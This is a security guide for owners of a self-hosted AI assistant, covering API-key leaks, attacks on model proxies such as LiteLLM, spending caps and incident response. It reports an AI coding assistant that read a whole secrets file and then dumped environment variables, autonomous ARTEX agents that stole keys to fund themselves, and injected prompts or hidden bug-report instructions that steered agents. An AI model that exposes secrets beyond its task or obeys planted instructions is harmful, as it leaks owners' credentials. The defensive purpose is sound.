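The model can also leak a key while doing what the owner asked. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that the security company NordLayer found at a business. An engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review software changes, and the project's instructions told the assistant to take an access token from a settings file. The file also contained production passwords and a login for the personnel system. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file, which sent its contents to the outside company that ran the model.

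Then the assistant started work on a fresh copy of the project that had no such file. It listed all the computer's environment variables instead, which contained more passwords. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and guides often recommend them as a safer place for keys than a file. Keys stored there are less likely to be published by accident, but an agent with a shell can print them.

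Nobody is known to have misused those passwords. The engineer would still have had to replace them, as the assistant recommended, because they were now in another company's systems and in the session's records.

### Model proxies that hold everybody's keys

A model proxy such as LiteLLM takes requests from several programs, adds the right provider key to each, and forwards them to several AI providers. An organisation can then manage keys and costs in one place, but an intruder who breaks into the proxy gets all the keys. An owner with one assistant and one provider has little reason to run a proxy.

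Attackers know that these servers hold API keys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports what attackers did on decoys that imitated LiteLLM and other AI software. Some tried LiteLLM's default master key, "sk-1234", which gives full control if the operator has never changed it. When it worked, they asked the model to state its name. The answer shows which provider's key is behind the proxy, which helps attackers decide whether to steal the key, use the model or move on.

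On other decoys, attackers exploited flaws. One, CVE-2026-59822, made LiteLLM accept any string as a token for its connections to outside tools. Another, CVE-2026-42271, let a visitor supply a command that LiteLLM ran while testing a connection, and attackers used it to install a cryptocurrency miner.

Some attackers who could run code on the server read the master key from LiteLLM's memory, because no file on the disk contained it. Keeping a key off the disk protects it from someone who copies files, but not from someone who can run code inside the program that uses it.

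Wiz also saw attackers send prompts to agent frameworks, telling the agent to use its shell to contact the attackers' server. If the server received a connection, the attackers knew that the agent had a shell and followed instructions from strangers, even though they never saw its reply. An exposed personal assistant with the same tools would be vulnerable to this attack.

Decoys show what attackers try, but they hold no real keys, so they can't show how often owners lose one. In one of the real intrusions Microsoft (2026) investigated, the attackers probably came in through an exposed LiteLLM server, using CVE-2026-42271 together with a second flaw. They stole credentials, got into the database behind the proxy, gave themselves lasting access to the machine and made money from its computing power.

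In another, they changed the code of RAGFlow, a program for building AI applications, at the point where users enter a provider key, so that they could intercept each newly configured key. An administrator who suspected a theft and entered a replacement key would have given them that one too.

Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* covers two further flaws, which the security company Check Point found:

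| Flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Use the lowest level of account, such as a read-only one, to reach the administrator's functions, read files on the server, replace the administrator's login and run code |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Redirect the proxy's requests to a server of their own and collect the provider keys sent with them |

The first flaw matters most to people who share a proxy. If Maya had set one up for the household and given Sam a read-only account to check costs, anyone with access to that account could have taken over the server.

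LiteLLM's developers fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9. That version is still too old, because the flaw that made LiteLLM accept any token affects every version before 1.84.0, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. Check Point says other AI software includes LiteLLM, so it may be running on machines where nobody knowingly installed it.

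The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes another serious flaw, which exposes the keys for every provider behind the proxy without requiring a login, and says that attackers are using it. It also cites a Censys count in which the number of LiteLLM servers reachable from the internet grew by 97% in nine months.

A firewall would have blocked all of these attacks from outside, but not the one that came through a software update in 2026. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in the public collection from which Python programmers install software. According to Airia, a company that sells AI security software, these versions collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers. In version 1.82.8, the code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. The malicious versions were available for about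 five hours. Over 600 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, accepted new versions of LiteLLM automatically, but nobody has established how many keys the attackers collected.

### AI agents that stole keys to pay for themselves

Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoy servers called MadPot. On 13 November 2026, CJ Moses of Amazon reported that some of them had received requests from AI agents between 3 October and 5 November. These decoys imitated popular services for reaching language models, and the requests contained the agents' operating memory, which held their instructions, plans and findings.

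The agents probably mistook the decoys for working model servers that they could use without paying. An agent sends its model the instructions and earlier results along with each new request, as OpenClaw's gateway does. Whoever runs the model server, in this case Amazon, can read all of it.

The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, a planning agent divides it into tasks, and worker agents run the tools and read the results. A developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX on 26 July 2026 and withdrew the code in October after reports of misuse. By then other users had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

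In the largest campaign, the agents repeatedly looked for AI applications open to the internet, took the API keys stored there, checked which ones worked and added those to a shared pool. They used the pooled keys to pay for the model requests they needed to look for more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* quotes Amazon's description of it as "a self-sustaining operation".

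The operators had told the agents to go through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' production sites to personal projects, skip government sites and targets in mainland China, and grade each key by whether it worked and what it could reach. Amazon attributes the activity with moderate confidence to several groups connected to China, partly because the prompts were in simplified Chinese and the computers used Chinese time zones.

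Hundreds of targets appear in the agents' records. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* lists the software involved:

- **Model proxies:** LiteLLM, One API, New API, Veloera and Sub2API
- **Programs for building AI applications:** Dify, FastGPT, Langflow and RAGFlow
- **Chat programs and model servers:** Open WebUI, LobeChat and Ollama

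The agents got in, or tried to, through default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, settings files open to the web, and known flaws. They also searched GitHub, software packages and container images for keys people had published by mistake. Amazon stressed that most of these weaknesses were familiar, but that the agents' speed and persistence were new.

The agents wrote the records themselves. Amazon could not confirm every result, and a listed target may not have lost anything. They are still strong evidence that the thefts were organised, because the agents had no reason to fake a campaign for Amazon to read.

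Some coverage gives the campaign a clearer start and end than the evidence supports. Cybernews says it started on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November, while the Columbus Post extends it to mid-November. Amazon's own dates mark only the period in which its decoys recorded the requests. The agents may have started earlier, and Moses's dates don't show that they stopped.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an alert about ARTEX on the same day as Amazon's post. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August and that some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Cybernews points out that the alert summarises earlier reports and describes no new incidents, so it only weakly confirms Amazon's findings.

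According to Help Net Security, Microsoft has evidence that attackers had used ARTEX since August to search GitHub for leaked secrets. They used the working ones to break into companies' cloud accounts and steal more keys, including keys for AI services. In one case, the attackers went from the search to the theft in five minutes.

Personal assistants weren't the main target. The operators preferred companies, and OpenClaw is not on the published lists of software. But Open WebUI is listed, and some owners connect it to their assistant by entering the gateway's token. An automated agent can also search one more address with very little effort, so being a small target is poor protection for an exposed server.

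### Ten seconds from theft to use

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, measured how soon a thief tries a stolen key. The author, a security researcher who writes under that name, runs a small group of decoy servers with a colleague. They placed .env files on them that seemed to contain credentials for Amazon's cloud. The credentials were canary tokens, which give no access to anything and raise an alert when someone tries to use them.

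On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials from one decoy. Ten seconds later, it tried to use them to request the cheapest text model Amazon sells on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Amazon refused all 19 attempts. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took a credential and tried the same model, again after ten seconds. Similar thefts took place on the days between.

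The post's summary gives the total as 53 credentials, but the text counts 52. The summary also implies that the thieves tried every credential within ten seconds, but the text gives that time only for the attempts on 29 August and 3 September. The text attributes a separate burst of attempts to a different group, which tested stolen credentials on Amazon's email and text-message services. The experiment therefore shows that a thief can use a key within seconds, but not how often that happens.

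The thief's script requested files in which AI tools keep their keys, including .env.openai, .claude.json and .cursor/mcp.json. It changed its name between requests, posing as the web crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The decoys were set up to give the files to anyone who requested them, so the script didn't break into anything. The same happens on a real server if somebody puts a website's .env file in the same folder as its other files and the web server publishes the whole folder. If Maya's club website runs on the same machine as the club's assistant, she should open the site's address followed by "/.env" in her browser and make sure she gets an error.

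hrbrmstr suggests that the thief wanted to resell the keys, to use the models, or to find out what else the credentials could do. A request to a very cheap model suits all of these, as it only has to show that the key works. Some people skip the key entirely. In January, Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, recorded probes that put this question to any model server that would answer, which he reads as a search for open models to use for free.

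Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Half of all new decoys received such an attempt within 107 minutes in 2026, compared with 19.5 hours in 2024. The number of attackers may not have risen as much, because one automated tool can make thousands of attempts.

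One decoy offered visiting programs a fake tool for fetching cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a visitor chose this tool 348 milliseconds after reading the tool descriptions and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then took 94 actions in under 13 minutes. Amazon believes, with moderate confidence, that the visitor was an AI agent working on its own.

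At that speed, an owner can't prevent misuse of a leaked key by noticing the leak quickly. By the time Maya has read an alert and logged in to her provider's website, the thief has had the key for several minutes. She has to set the key's limits before it leaks.

### Keeping keys out of files the model can read

The owner's first step should be to keep API keys where the model can't read them, because this protects against mistakes as well as attacks. The model then can't repeat a key in a chat, send it to the model's provider or follow an injected instruction to post it on a website.

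OpenClaw warns that the agent can read plain-text keys in any file it can open, including openclaw.json, auth-profiles.json, .env and the generated models.json files. Owners who installed an early version may have keys in several of these. The last three are easy to overlook because the owner may never have edited them.

Withholding the shell and file tools protects both the keys and the access rules, as does a sandbox without access to the .openclaw folder.

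Netclaw, another self-hosted assistant, builds the restriction into the software. Netclaw's *Secrets Management* describes a fixed rule that bars the agent from its secrets file and key folder, and a filter that removes anything resembling a secret from a tool's output before the model reads it. Like log redaction, the filter misses any secret that doesn't match its patterns.

Keys also reach the model when the owner types them into a chat. If Maya asks for help with a new weather service and pastes in its key, the key goes to the model's provider and into the transcript, and on Telegram it also stays in the chat history. She should instead enter it on the control page, under Settings and then Secrets. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* also mentions a masked tool for entering keys and tells owners never to answer the assistant's ordinary questions with a credential.

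A folder of code from the internet can contain its own .env file. When the assistant works in such a folder, OpenClaw ignores any provider keys in that file and any settings that would change the address a chat adapter connects to. Without this rule, a stranger's project could switch the assistant to the stranger's model account without the user noticing, and the stranger might then see the conversations. The project could also send a chat adapter's traffic to the wrong server, which is the same result as Check Point's redirection flaw in LiteLLM.

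### File permissions and disk encryption

File permissions determine which user accounts on a computer may open a file. On Linux and macOS, Maya can set them with two commands:

```
chmod 700 ~/.openclaw
chmod 600 ~/.openclaw/openclaw.json
```

The first lets only her account open the folder, and the second lets only her account read or change the settings file. The command "openclaw doctor" can check both and offer to correct them.

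This doesn't keep out a malicious skill or any other program running under the same account, which is one more reason to give the gateway its own account.

OpenClaw also recommends full-disk encryption, which protects the keys if somebody steals the computer while it is off. While the gateway is running, the disk is unlocked and every program can read the files as usual.

NVIDIA's assistant software NemoClaw relies on permissions alone. According to NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026), it keeps credentials in a plain-text file with the same two permission values. Netclaw also encrypts the credentials in its file. Encryption helps if the file ends up in a backup or an accidentally shared folder without the encryption key. Software on the machine that can read both the file and the key can still decrypt the credentials.

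### Keys in a separate store

An owner can also keep the key out of the assistant's files. With OpenClaw's system for this, SecretRefs, the settings contain a reference to where the key is stored, and the gateway fetches the key and holds it in memory. OpenClaw supplies instructions for the password managers 1Password and Bitwarden and for three tools more common among programmers, HashiCorp Vault, pass and sops.

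This protects keys against anyone who only copies files, as the ClawHavoc skills did. It also lets Maya post her settings file in a help forum without posting her key. According to OpenClaw, when she chooses this option during setup, the gateway checks that it can fetch the key before it saves the reference.

Replacing a key with a reference doesn't protect it while an old copy is still in another file. OpenClaw says the protection is complete only after the owner has moved every supported credential and the command "openclaw secrets audit --check" finds none left in plain text. Because plain-text credentials still work and each one needs its own reference, an owner can easily move the main key and forget the rest.

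A store also gives less protection against an agent with a shell. If the gateway can get a key from the password manager without asking Maya, a command the agent runs under the same account may be able to do the same. Requiring Maya's approval each time would prevent this, but then the assistant couldn't restart while she was asleep.

OpenClaw 2.0 added its own store for secrets in August 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register, says the store doesn't encrypt secrets on disk. OpenClaw says the store is part of the gateway's local database and that protected values are "write-only after saving", so the owner can replace a value but can't display it again.

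Write-only access stops a visitor to the control page from reading the key off the screen, but it doesn't encrypt the key, so it gives no protection against a program that opens the database directly. OpenClaw's description of the store doesn't contradict the August report, and the advice to encrypt the whole disk still stands. Owners should assume the store is unencrypted and prefer an external one for their most valuable keys. The built-in store is still better than a .env file, because it keeps keys out of files that people share or publish by accident.

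OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* also describes an optional proxy, off by default, for the assistant's outgoing traffic, with a list of permitted destinations. The list limits theft because an agent that has read a key can't send it to any other address.

### One key per assistant, with a spending cap

Maya's family assistant and her football club's assistant should have different provider keys. If the club's key leaks, she can cancel it without stopping the family's assistant. The provider's usage page will also show which key somebody is misusing, which it couldn't do if both assistants shared one.

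The cap determines how much she can lose. Providers charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not an access token. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 at a list price of $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes. Prices vary widely between models, and the loss rises or falls in proportion.

Suppose the thief uses the key as fast as the account allows, and that the limit is 2 million tokens in and 400,000 out per minute, which is realistic for an established business account. The cost per minute is

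2 × $5 + 0.4 × $25 = $20,

or $28,800 a day. A new private account might allow a fortieth of that, 50,000 tokens in and 10,000 out, which comes to $0.50 a minute or $720 a day. If the theft happens on a Friday evening and Maya notices on Monday evening, the totals are:

| | Large account | Small account |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $86,400 | $2,160 |
| Cap of $300 a month | $300 | $300 |
| Cap of $10 a day | About $30 | About $30 |

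The monthly cap allows the same spending over 30 days as the daily cap, but on the large account the thief would use up the whole monthly cap in 15 minutes. The daily cap limits the thief to $10 between resets, so Maya may pay a fourth $10 if the three days span four calendar dates.

A cap can also take effect late. If the provider updated its count only every five minutes, the thief could spend $100 on the large account before the $10 cap stopped the requests. Some limits only trigger an email to the owner and let the spending continue, so Maya should check which kind she has. If a provider sells credit in advance, a small balance with automatic top-up turned off also works as a cap.

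Published estimates of such losses are similar. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* puts the cost to a victim at over $46,000 a day for Claude 2 and over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, both of which are now long out-of-date models. Claude 3 Opus cost three times as much per token as the price used here, so the same use would now cost about $33,000 a day. These figures are worst cases, because they assume that the thief uses the whole allowance around the clock. Rankiteo also reports that thieves resell this access on Telegram and Discord as cheap chatbot subscriptions, and a reseller with enough customers could use nearly the whole allowance.

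Once a thief has used up the day's $10 cap, Maya's assistant stops answering until the next day. That is inconvenient, but she learns that something is wrong, whereas with an uncapped key she would not find out until the bill arrived. She should watch the assistant's normal use for a week or two, then set the cap a little above it.

A model proxy can set daily spending caps when the provider doesn't offer them. LiteLLM, for example, can issue its own keys and give each a budget, so the assistant never holds the real provider key. For a household, LiteLLM's record of flaws outweighs this advantage, especially if the proxy would be reachable from the internet. Anyone who already runs it should change the master key, keep the proxy off public addresses and update it promptly.

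An assistant's key for a large cloud service should also be restricted to calling the model the assistant uses, with no right to create users or subscribe to anything. Rankiteo describes thieves who used a stolen Amazon key to create a new user in the victim's account and subscribe to expensive models. A cap on the original key wouldn't have limited the new user.

### Accounts that belong to the assistant

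Most of the other secrets in the .openclaw folder have no spending cap. A WhatsApp login, for example, gives access to every chat. To limit the loss if one of these leaks, the owner has to limit what the account contains.

OpenClaw advises companies that share an agent to give it its own operating-system user, browser profile and accounts, and never to sign it in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager. The advice also suits a household. Instead of connecting her own email account, Maya could open a new one for the assistant and forward the messages she wants it to handle, such as school newsletters and delivery notices. A thief with that login could read the forwarded messages but couldn't reset her bank password, because the bank writes to her other address.

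Maya can likewise share her calendar with the assistant's account, read-only if the assistant doesn't need to add events. On WhatsApp, the assistant would need its own phone number. A Telegram bot is already a separate account, so a thief with its token can't open Maya's private chats with other people.

Services that issue tokens for programs usually let the owner choose what a token may do and when it expires. The Columbus Post describes an intrusion at a customer of the internet company Cloudflare. The attackers held a token for the whole account, with no limit on the IP addresses it worked from or the number of requests. Investigators saw about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded. The Columbus Post advises security teams to give each token an expiry date and to limit its permissions and the IP addresses it works from.

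An expiry date helps protect tokens the owner has forgotten, though it does little against a thief who needs a token for only ten seconds. If Maya tries a skill for controlling the lights and then abandons it, its token stays in the assistant's files. If the token expires after 90 days, an attacker who finds it in an old backup after that can't use it.

Separate accounts make the assistant less convenient. It can't find the plumber's invoice in Maya's main mailbox, and she has to remember to forward things. An owner who connects the main mailbox anyway can reduce the risk by giving the assistant permission to read but not to send or delete. A thief could still read everything, including password-reset messages, so the accounts that depend on that mailbox need a second login step that doesn't go through email.

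## Testing the setup and responding to an exposure

Spending caps and separate accounts limit losses after the access rules have failed. An owner can test the rules before then by trying actions they should block. Most of these attempts should fail, so each one needs to be paired with one that works, such as a message from Maya's own account, to show that the setup isn't broken.

### Five attempts that should fail

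Maya first writes down who may do what, in ordinary sentences such as "Tom may ask about the calendar in a private chat" and "nobody but me may use the assistant in the club's group". For each sentence, she then tries one thing it allows and one it forbids. The friend with the second account again stands in for a stranger, and the first two attempts below repeat that earlier test.

| Attempt | Expected result | Likely cause if it succeeds |
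|---|---|---|
| The friend asks the bot for today's date in a private chat | No reply under "allowlist"; only a pairing code under "pairing" | The policy is "open" and the list contains "*" |
| The friend takes Maya's display name and photo and asks again | The same as before | The list contains a name, or dangerouslyAllowNameMatching is on |
| Tom mentions the bot in the club's group | No reply | groupAllowFrom is missing, or the group policy is "open" |
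| Maya's phone, on mobile data with Tailscale off, opens her home's public address at port 18789 | The browser can't connect | The router forwards the port, or Docker has published it |
| A computer that has never paired connects with a token Maya has just replaced | The gateway refuses it | The gateway still reads an old copy of the token |

Tom is a better tester than the friend for the club's group. If groupAllowFrom is missing, OpenClaw falls back on the list for private chats, which already includes Tom. The friend would get no answer whether or not the setting is missing.

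Maya has to turn off Tailscale on the phone before the test, or the phone may connect over the private network as intended. If the phone then shows a page that asks for the token, the test has failed, because strangers can reach the gateway too. An owner who uses a reverse proxy should see the proxy's login page at its web address and nothing at port 18789.

For the token, she can use a command from OpenClaw's runbook on a computer connected through an SSH tunnel:

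```
openclaw gateway probe --url ws://127.0.0.1:18789 --token "$OLD_TOKEN"
```

She passes the token explicitly because the command may not use the saved credentials when she specifies an address. With the new token, the gateway should either accept the connection or require device approval. A laptop that has already paired is a poor choice for this test because it has its own device token. If the old token still works, the gateway may be reading it from an environment variable. One common mistake listed in solomonneas.dev's *Agent Incident Runbook* is replacing a token but leaving the old one in the file that starts the service.

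Limits on tools are harder to test by chatting. If Tom asks the assistant to list Maya's files and it declines, it may still have the tools to do so and might comply with the next request. The command "openclaw policy" shows the actual tool rules. According to OpenClaw, an agent with the message tool can by default send to other conversations and other chat apps. Maya's deny lists don't name that tool, so Tom might be able to have the assistant write to her colleagues. He can test this harmlessly by asking it to send "test" to another of Maya's own chats.

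### What the audit command checks

The command "openclaw security audit" looks for risky settings that a test message might not reveal. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* advises owners to run it after any change to the settings and before they open the gateway to a network. It checks who can reach the assistant and with which tools, how the gateway listens and authenticates, and whether other accounts on the machine can read its files. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* gives a severity for each finding, including these:

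| Finding | Severity |
|---|---|
| The gateway listens beyond its own machine without a token or password | Critical |
| Tailscale Funnel is on | Critical |
| Webhooks use the same token as the gateway | Critical |
| Commands run without a prompt | Warning or critical |
| Requests carry proxy headers, but the owner has not listed a trusted proxy | Warning |
| The .openclaw folder is in iCloud, Dropbox or another synced folder | Warning |
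| File tools are off, but the shell is on | Warning |
| Tailscale Serve is on | Information |

Owners who remove the file tools probably want the assistant to leave files alone, and they could easily overlook that a shell command can change files just as well. The finding about prompts concerns an OpenClaw default, so an owner may get it without having changed anything. The developers describe the finding as a warning about a broad setting, not proof of a bug.

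Adding "--deep" makes the audit try a live connection to the gateway and scan the code of plugins and skills. According to OpenClaw, the scan covers up to 500 files per add-on, skips files larger than 1 MiB, and prints a warning if it left files out. Adding "--fix" turns "open" group policies into allow-lists and tightens file permissions, but it won't close a port or replace a weak token. It would also stop the assistant from answering a group that Maya had opened on purpose.

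The audit can also catch listed names that the renamed account didn't use. The documentation of openskynet, a modified copy of OpenClaw, describes warnings for Discord, Slack and several other apps when a list contains names or email addresses instead of permanent IDs.

An owner can suppress findings they have accepted, and the audit then reports that it has left some out. OpenClaw requires approval before the assistant can add or remove a suppression through the shell, unless commands run without prompts. That is the default, so an injected instruction could hide a finding. The owner should check the suppressed findings from time to time, using the "--json" option to include them in the output.

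None of the documented checks connects from another machine, so Maya also needs the phone test. If her router forwards port 18789 and the gateway has a good token, the audit may find nothing critical even though anyone on the internet can reach the login page.

### Valid rules that the owner didn't mean

The audit also can't check the rules against what the owner wanted. If the babysitter stopped working for the family in June, her number is still a valid entry. A group list with two numbers is also valid whether or not Maya meant to include Tom.

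Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, argue that OpenClaw's design makes such mistakes likely. The IBM Research team reviewed the code as it stood in February 2026 and found allow-lists at almost every layer, including private chats, groups, plugins, tools and devices. Rules can apply to the whole gateway, one agent, one session or one tool, and the order of precedence is complex. They conclude that owners may weaken their protection without knowing it, and that an audit can miss the error because each rule is valid by itself.

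OpenClaw combines settings differently depending on their type. A tool that the owner denies at any level stays denied. But an agent's own tool profile overrides the general one, so setting "minimal" for the whole gateway does not limit an agent that has a broader profile. If one list of senders is missing, OpenClaw uses another in its place. The audit warns about overridden profiles, but Maya has to work out the combined effect of the other settings herself or test it.

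In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues ran penetration tests on two proprietary products, and one test is good evidence that experts can write a rule that permits more than they intended. The product was an assistant for fixing software bugs, and its developers let it run only commands from an approved list. Two of the approved commands could start other programs. The developers had blocked one option that did this but missed another, so the researchers could run any command they liked. The researchers did not study owners, so their paper doesn't show how often people make such mistakes.

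Human approval did not protect that product either. Someone had to tag a bug report before the assistant worked on it, but the researchers put instructions in the report that the normal display didn't show. OpenClaw's "allowlist" and "ask" modes for commands probably have similar gaps. One, which the audit flags, is that an approved program may be able to run code passed to it on the command line.

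The paper calls for researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes so that users don't have to be security experts. Until those exist, a short configuration is easier to get right than a complicated one. If Maya needs a fifth exception to restrict Sam's access, setting up a second gateway may be less work.

### How well the code enforces the rules

A rule that matches the owner's intention can still fail if the code that applies it has a flaw. In the blog post that answered *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw gave the state of its security reports on 30 April 2026:

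| | All reports since 10 January | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 |
| Published as real flaws | 535 | 14 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 |

The developers closed 87% of the critical reports as invalid, compared with 54% of the others. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include "the agent runs commands", complaints that someone who already has the token can do harm, and submissions that sound technical but include nothing exploitable. A headline about a critical OpenClaw flaw is therefore weak evidence until the project or an independent researcher confirms the flaw.

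The figures are a weaker measure of how safe the software is. The developers use their own trust model to decide which reports are invalid, so a report that one approved user can read another's conversations counts as invalid. Tom's employer might consider it a real flaw. The 535 published reports are a large number for a few months, close to the 470 that Suwansathit and colleagues counted two weeks earlier, but the total depends on how many people were looking as well as how many flaws there were. CVE counts will also differ, because OpenClaw's *Incident response* allows the project to document low-risk findings without a CVE number.

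The security company Cyera found four flaws in OpenClaw. One of them, CVE-2026-44118, let a program on the gateway's machine claim to be acting for the owner, and the gateway did not check the claim against the program's login. The program could then change the gateway's settings and scheduled tasks. The gateway now gives owner and non-owner programs separate tokens and uses the token to decide whether a program is acting for the owner. Two of the other flaws were in a sandbox, where an attacker could change a file's location after the software checked it but before the software opened the file. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) reports that version 2026.4.22 fixed all four.

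By the summer, the security firm Trail of Bits had examined OpenClaw more thoroughly under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which engineers use AI models to search open-source software for flaws. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that engineers check the findings before passing them to a project's maintainers, which avoids the flood of bad reports Steinberger described.

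OpenClaw published a recap in September, *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit Through OpenAI's Patch the Planet Initiative*. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of it, gives 24 confirmed flaws: 2 high, 16 medium and 6 low in severity, with none critical. The developers fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the latter from the long-term support line. Three kinds of mistake recurred:

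- **Permissions lost along the way.** A request could start with limited rights, and a later step did not apply the limits.
- **Several names for one thing.** A check on one internal name did not always cover the same thing under another.
- **A check on one thing and an action on another.** The software approved a resource or action and then used a different one, much as in Cyera's sandbox flaws.

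The reviewers also found that a person's access could continue after it was revoked. If Maya removed Tom while the assistant was working on a long task for him, it could keep working with his old permissions. The developers needed to check permissions again while a task was running. After removing someone, an owner can also reduce this risk by stopping that person's running tasks or restarting the gateway, especially on an older version.

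This review is the best evidence about the enforcing code, because specialists confirmed each flaw and the list doesn't depend on what outsiders chose to report. The specialists found these flaws after hundreds of published fixes, which suggests that outside reports had missed whole kinds of error. They found no critical flaws, but that doesn't prove there are none, and the review can't cover code written since. The project published the recap itself and has an interest in how the result looks, because OpenAI ran the programme and Steinberger leads a team at OpenAI.

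For what goes wrong in ordinary use, the closest source is a study from York University in Canada. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026 and 358 security-tagged issues from its GitHub page. After two AI models had filtered the posts and people had checked the results, 162 posts and 180 issues described a concrete concern. The researchers assigned each one or more labels from a standard catalogue of software weaknesses:

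| Category | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, including skills | 61 | 11.7% |
| Stored secrets | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Runaway use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

Access is the largest category, but it is broad. It covers exposed gateways, weak passwords, failed sender checks and assistants that did more than their owners had allowed. One user complained that the assistant had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. That could be a flaw or a result of OpenClaw's default, which lets agents send messages across apps.

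Akhond and colleagues state that a label means a report contains evidence of a weakness, and that they did not confirm whether anyone could exploit it. The Reddit posts supplied 329 of the 521 labels, about two per post, so posters who listed several worries count for more. Some posts also repeat the news. One mentions "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", which matches the figure in the Hong Kong university's January alert and isn't a new incident. The study is good evidence of what users and developers worry about, but it provides little evidence of how often the checks fail.

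The Reddit users' advice is more useful to an owner than the percentages. Of 543 suggestions in the comments, 27% were about giving the assistant less access and 17% were about isolating it from the rest of the machine. The study didn't test whether any of the suggestions worked, but limiting access and isolating the assistant both protect an owner even when the code has an undiscovered flaw.

### A gateway found open to the internet

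Suppose Maya runs the phone test on the family's gateway and the login page appears. Months ago, following a guide, she set gateway.bind to "lan" and forwarded port 18789 on the router, then forgot about it. The assistant has shell access in her own chats, and she had connected it to her email.

An exposed login page doesn't by itself mean that anyone got in. A break-in is unlikely if the token was random and the software was up to date the whole time the port was open. Over several months, more than one version may have run, and an older one may have had a flaw that bypassed the token, even if the current version doesn't.

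To close the exposure, Maya deletes the forwarding rule on the router and stops the gateway. On a Mac, she may have to quit the OpenClaw app if it supervises the gateway. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* also recommends switching the gateway back to loopback and disabling risky chats at this point, but those changes overwrite the settings file. Since the gateway is off, she can copy the file first.

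**Preserving the records.** She copies the whole .openclaw folder and the logs to another disk before she edits or restarts anything. By default, OpenClaw writes one log file per day to /tmp/openclaw, and many systems empty /tmp when they restart. OpenClaw's pages are inconsistent about whether transcripts are in separate files or in the agent's database, which is another reason to copy everything. If the gateway runs in a Docker container, she should stop the container without deleting it, because deleting it may also delete the logs inside. The copy contains every secret the assistant had, so it needs the same protection as the original.

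**Replace the credentials.** OpenClaw's order is the gateway's token or password, then the copies on remote clients, then provider keys and chat logins. This makes sense for a gateway that is still running, because anyone with the old token could return and read the new keys. With Maya's gateway off, the token is useless for the moment, whereas a stolen provider key or email login works from anywhere. She can therefore cancel those at once and put their replacements in last:

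| Order | What Maya does | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancels the assistant's access to her email and other connected accounts | An intruder could read password-reset messages and take over further accounts |
| 2 | Cancels the provider key on the provider's website | The intruder can spend money until she does |
| 3 | Replaces the Telegram bot token and logs out the assistant's WhatsApp session, if it has one | The intruder could read or send messages |
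| 4 | Generates a new gateway token, and removes old copies from environment files | The gateway must not start again with a secret that others may know |
| 5 | Updates the token on her laptop and in her scripts | They can't connect without it |
| 6 | Enters new provider keys and account logins | Nobody with an old token can now read them, if the checks below find nothing |

Transcripts may contain other passwords that someone pasted into a chat, and those need replacing too. If the provider's usage page shows requests she can't explain, she should cancel that key before she copies anything.

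**Finding out what happened.** Maya reads the copied logs and transcripts for connections from unfamiliar addresses, conversations she doesn't recognise and commands that nobody in the family asked for. Cyera warns that each step of such an attack "looks like normal agent behavior", so she has to compare the requests with what the family did. A log with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that nobody got in, because the records may not go back to when the port opened, and an intruder with shell access could have edited them.

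If she finds a command she can't explain, or can't rule one out, she should reinstall the computer's operating system instead of trying to clean it. Eykholt and colleagues note that the assistant runs with the owner's privileges and can reach its own program files, so someone controlling it could switch off its security features. The intruder might then also control the results of any audit run on that machine. She should restore the family's documents and settings from a backup made before the port was open, if she has one.

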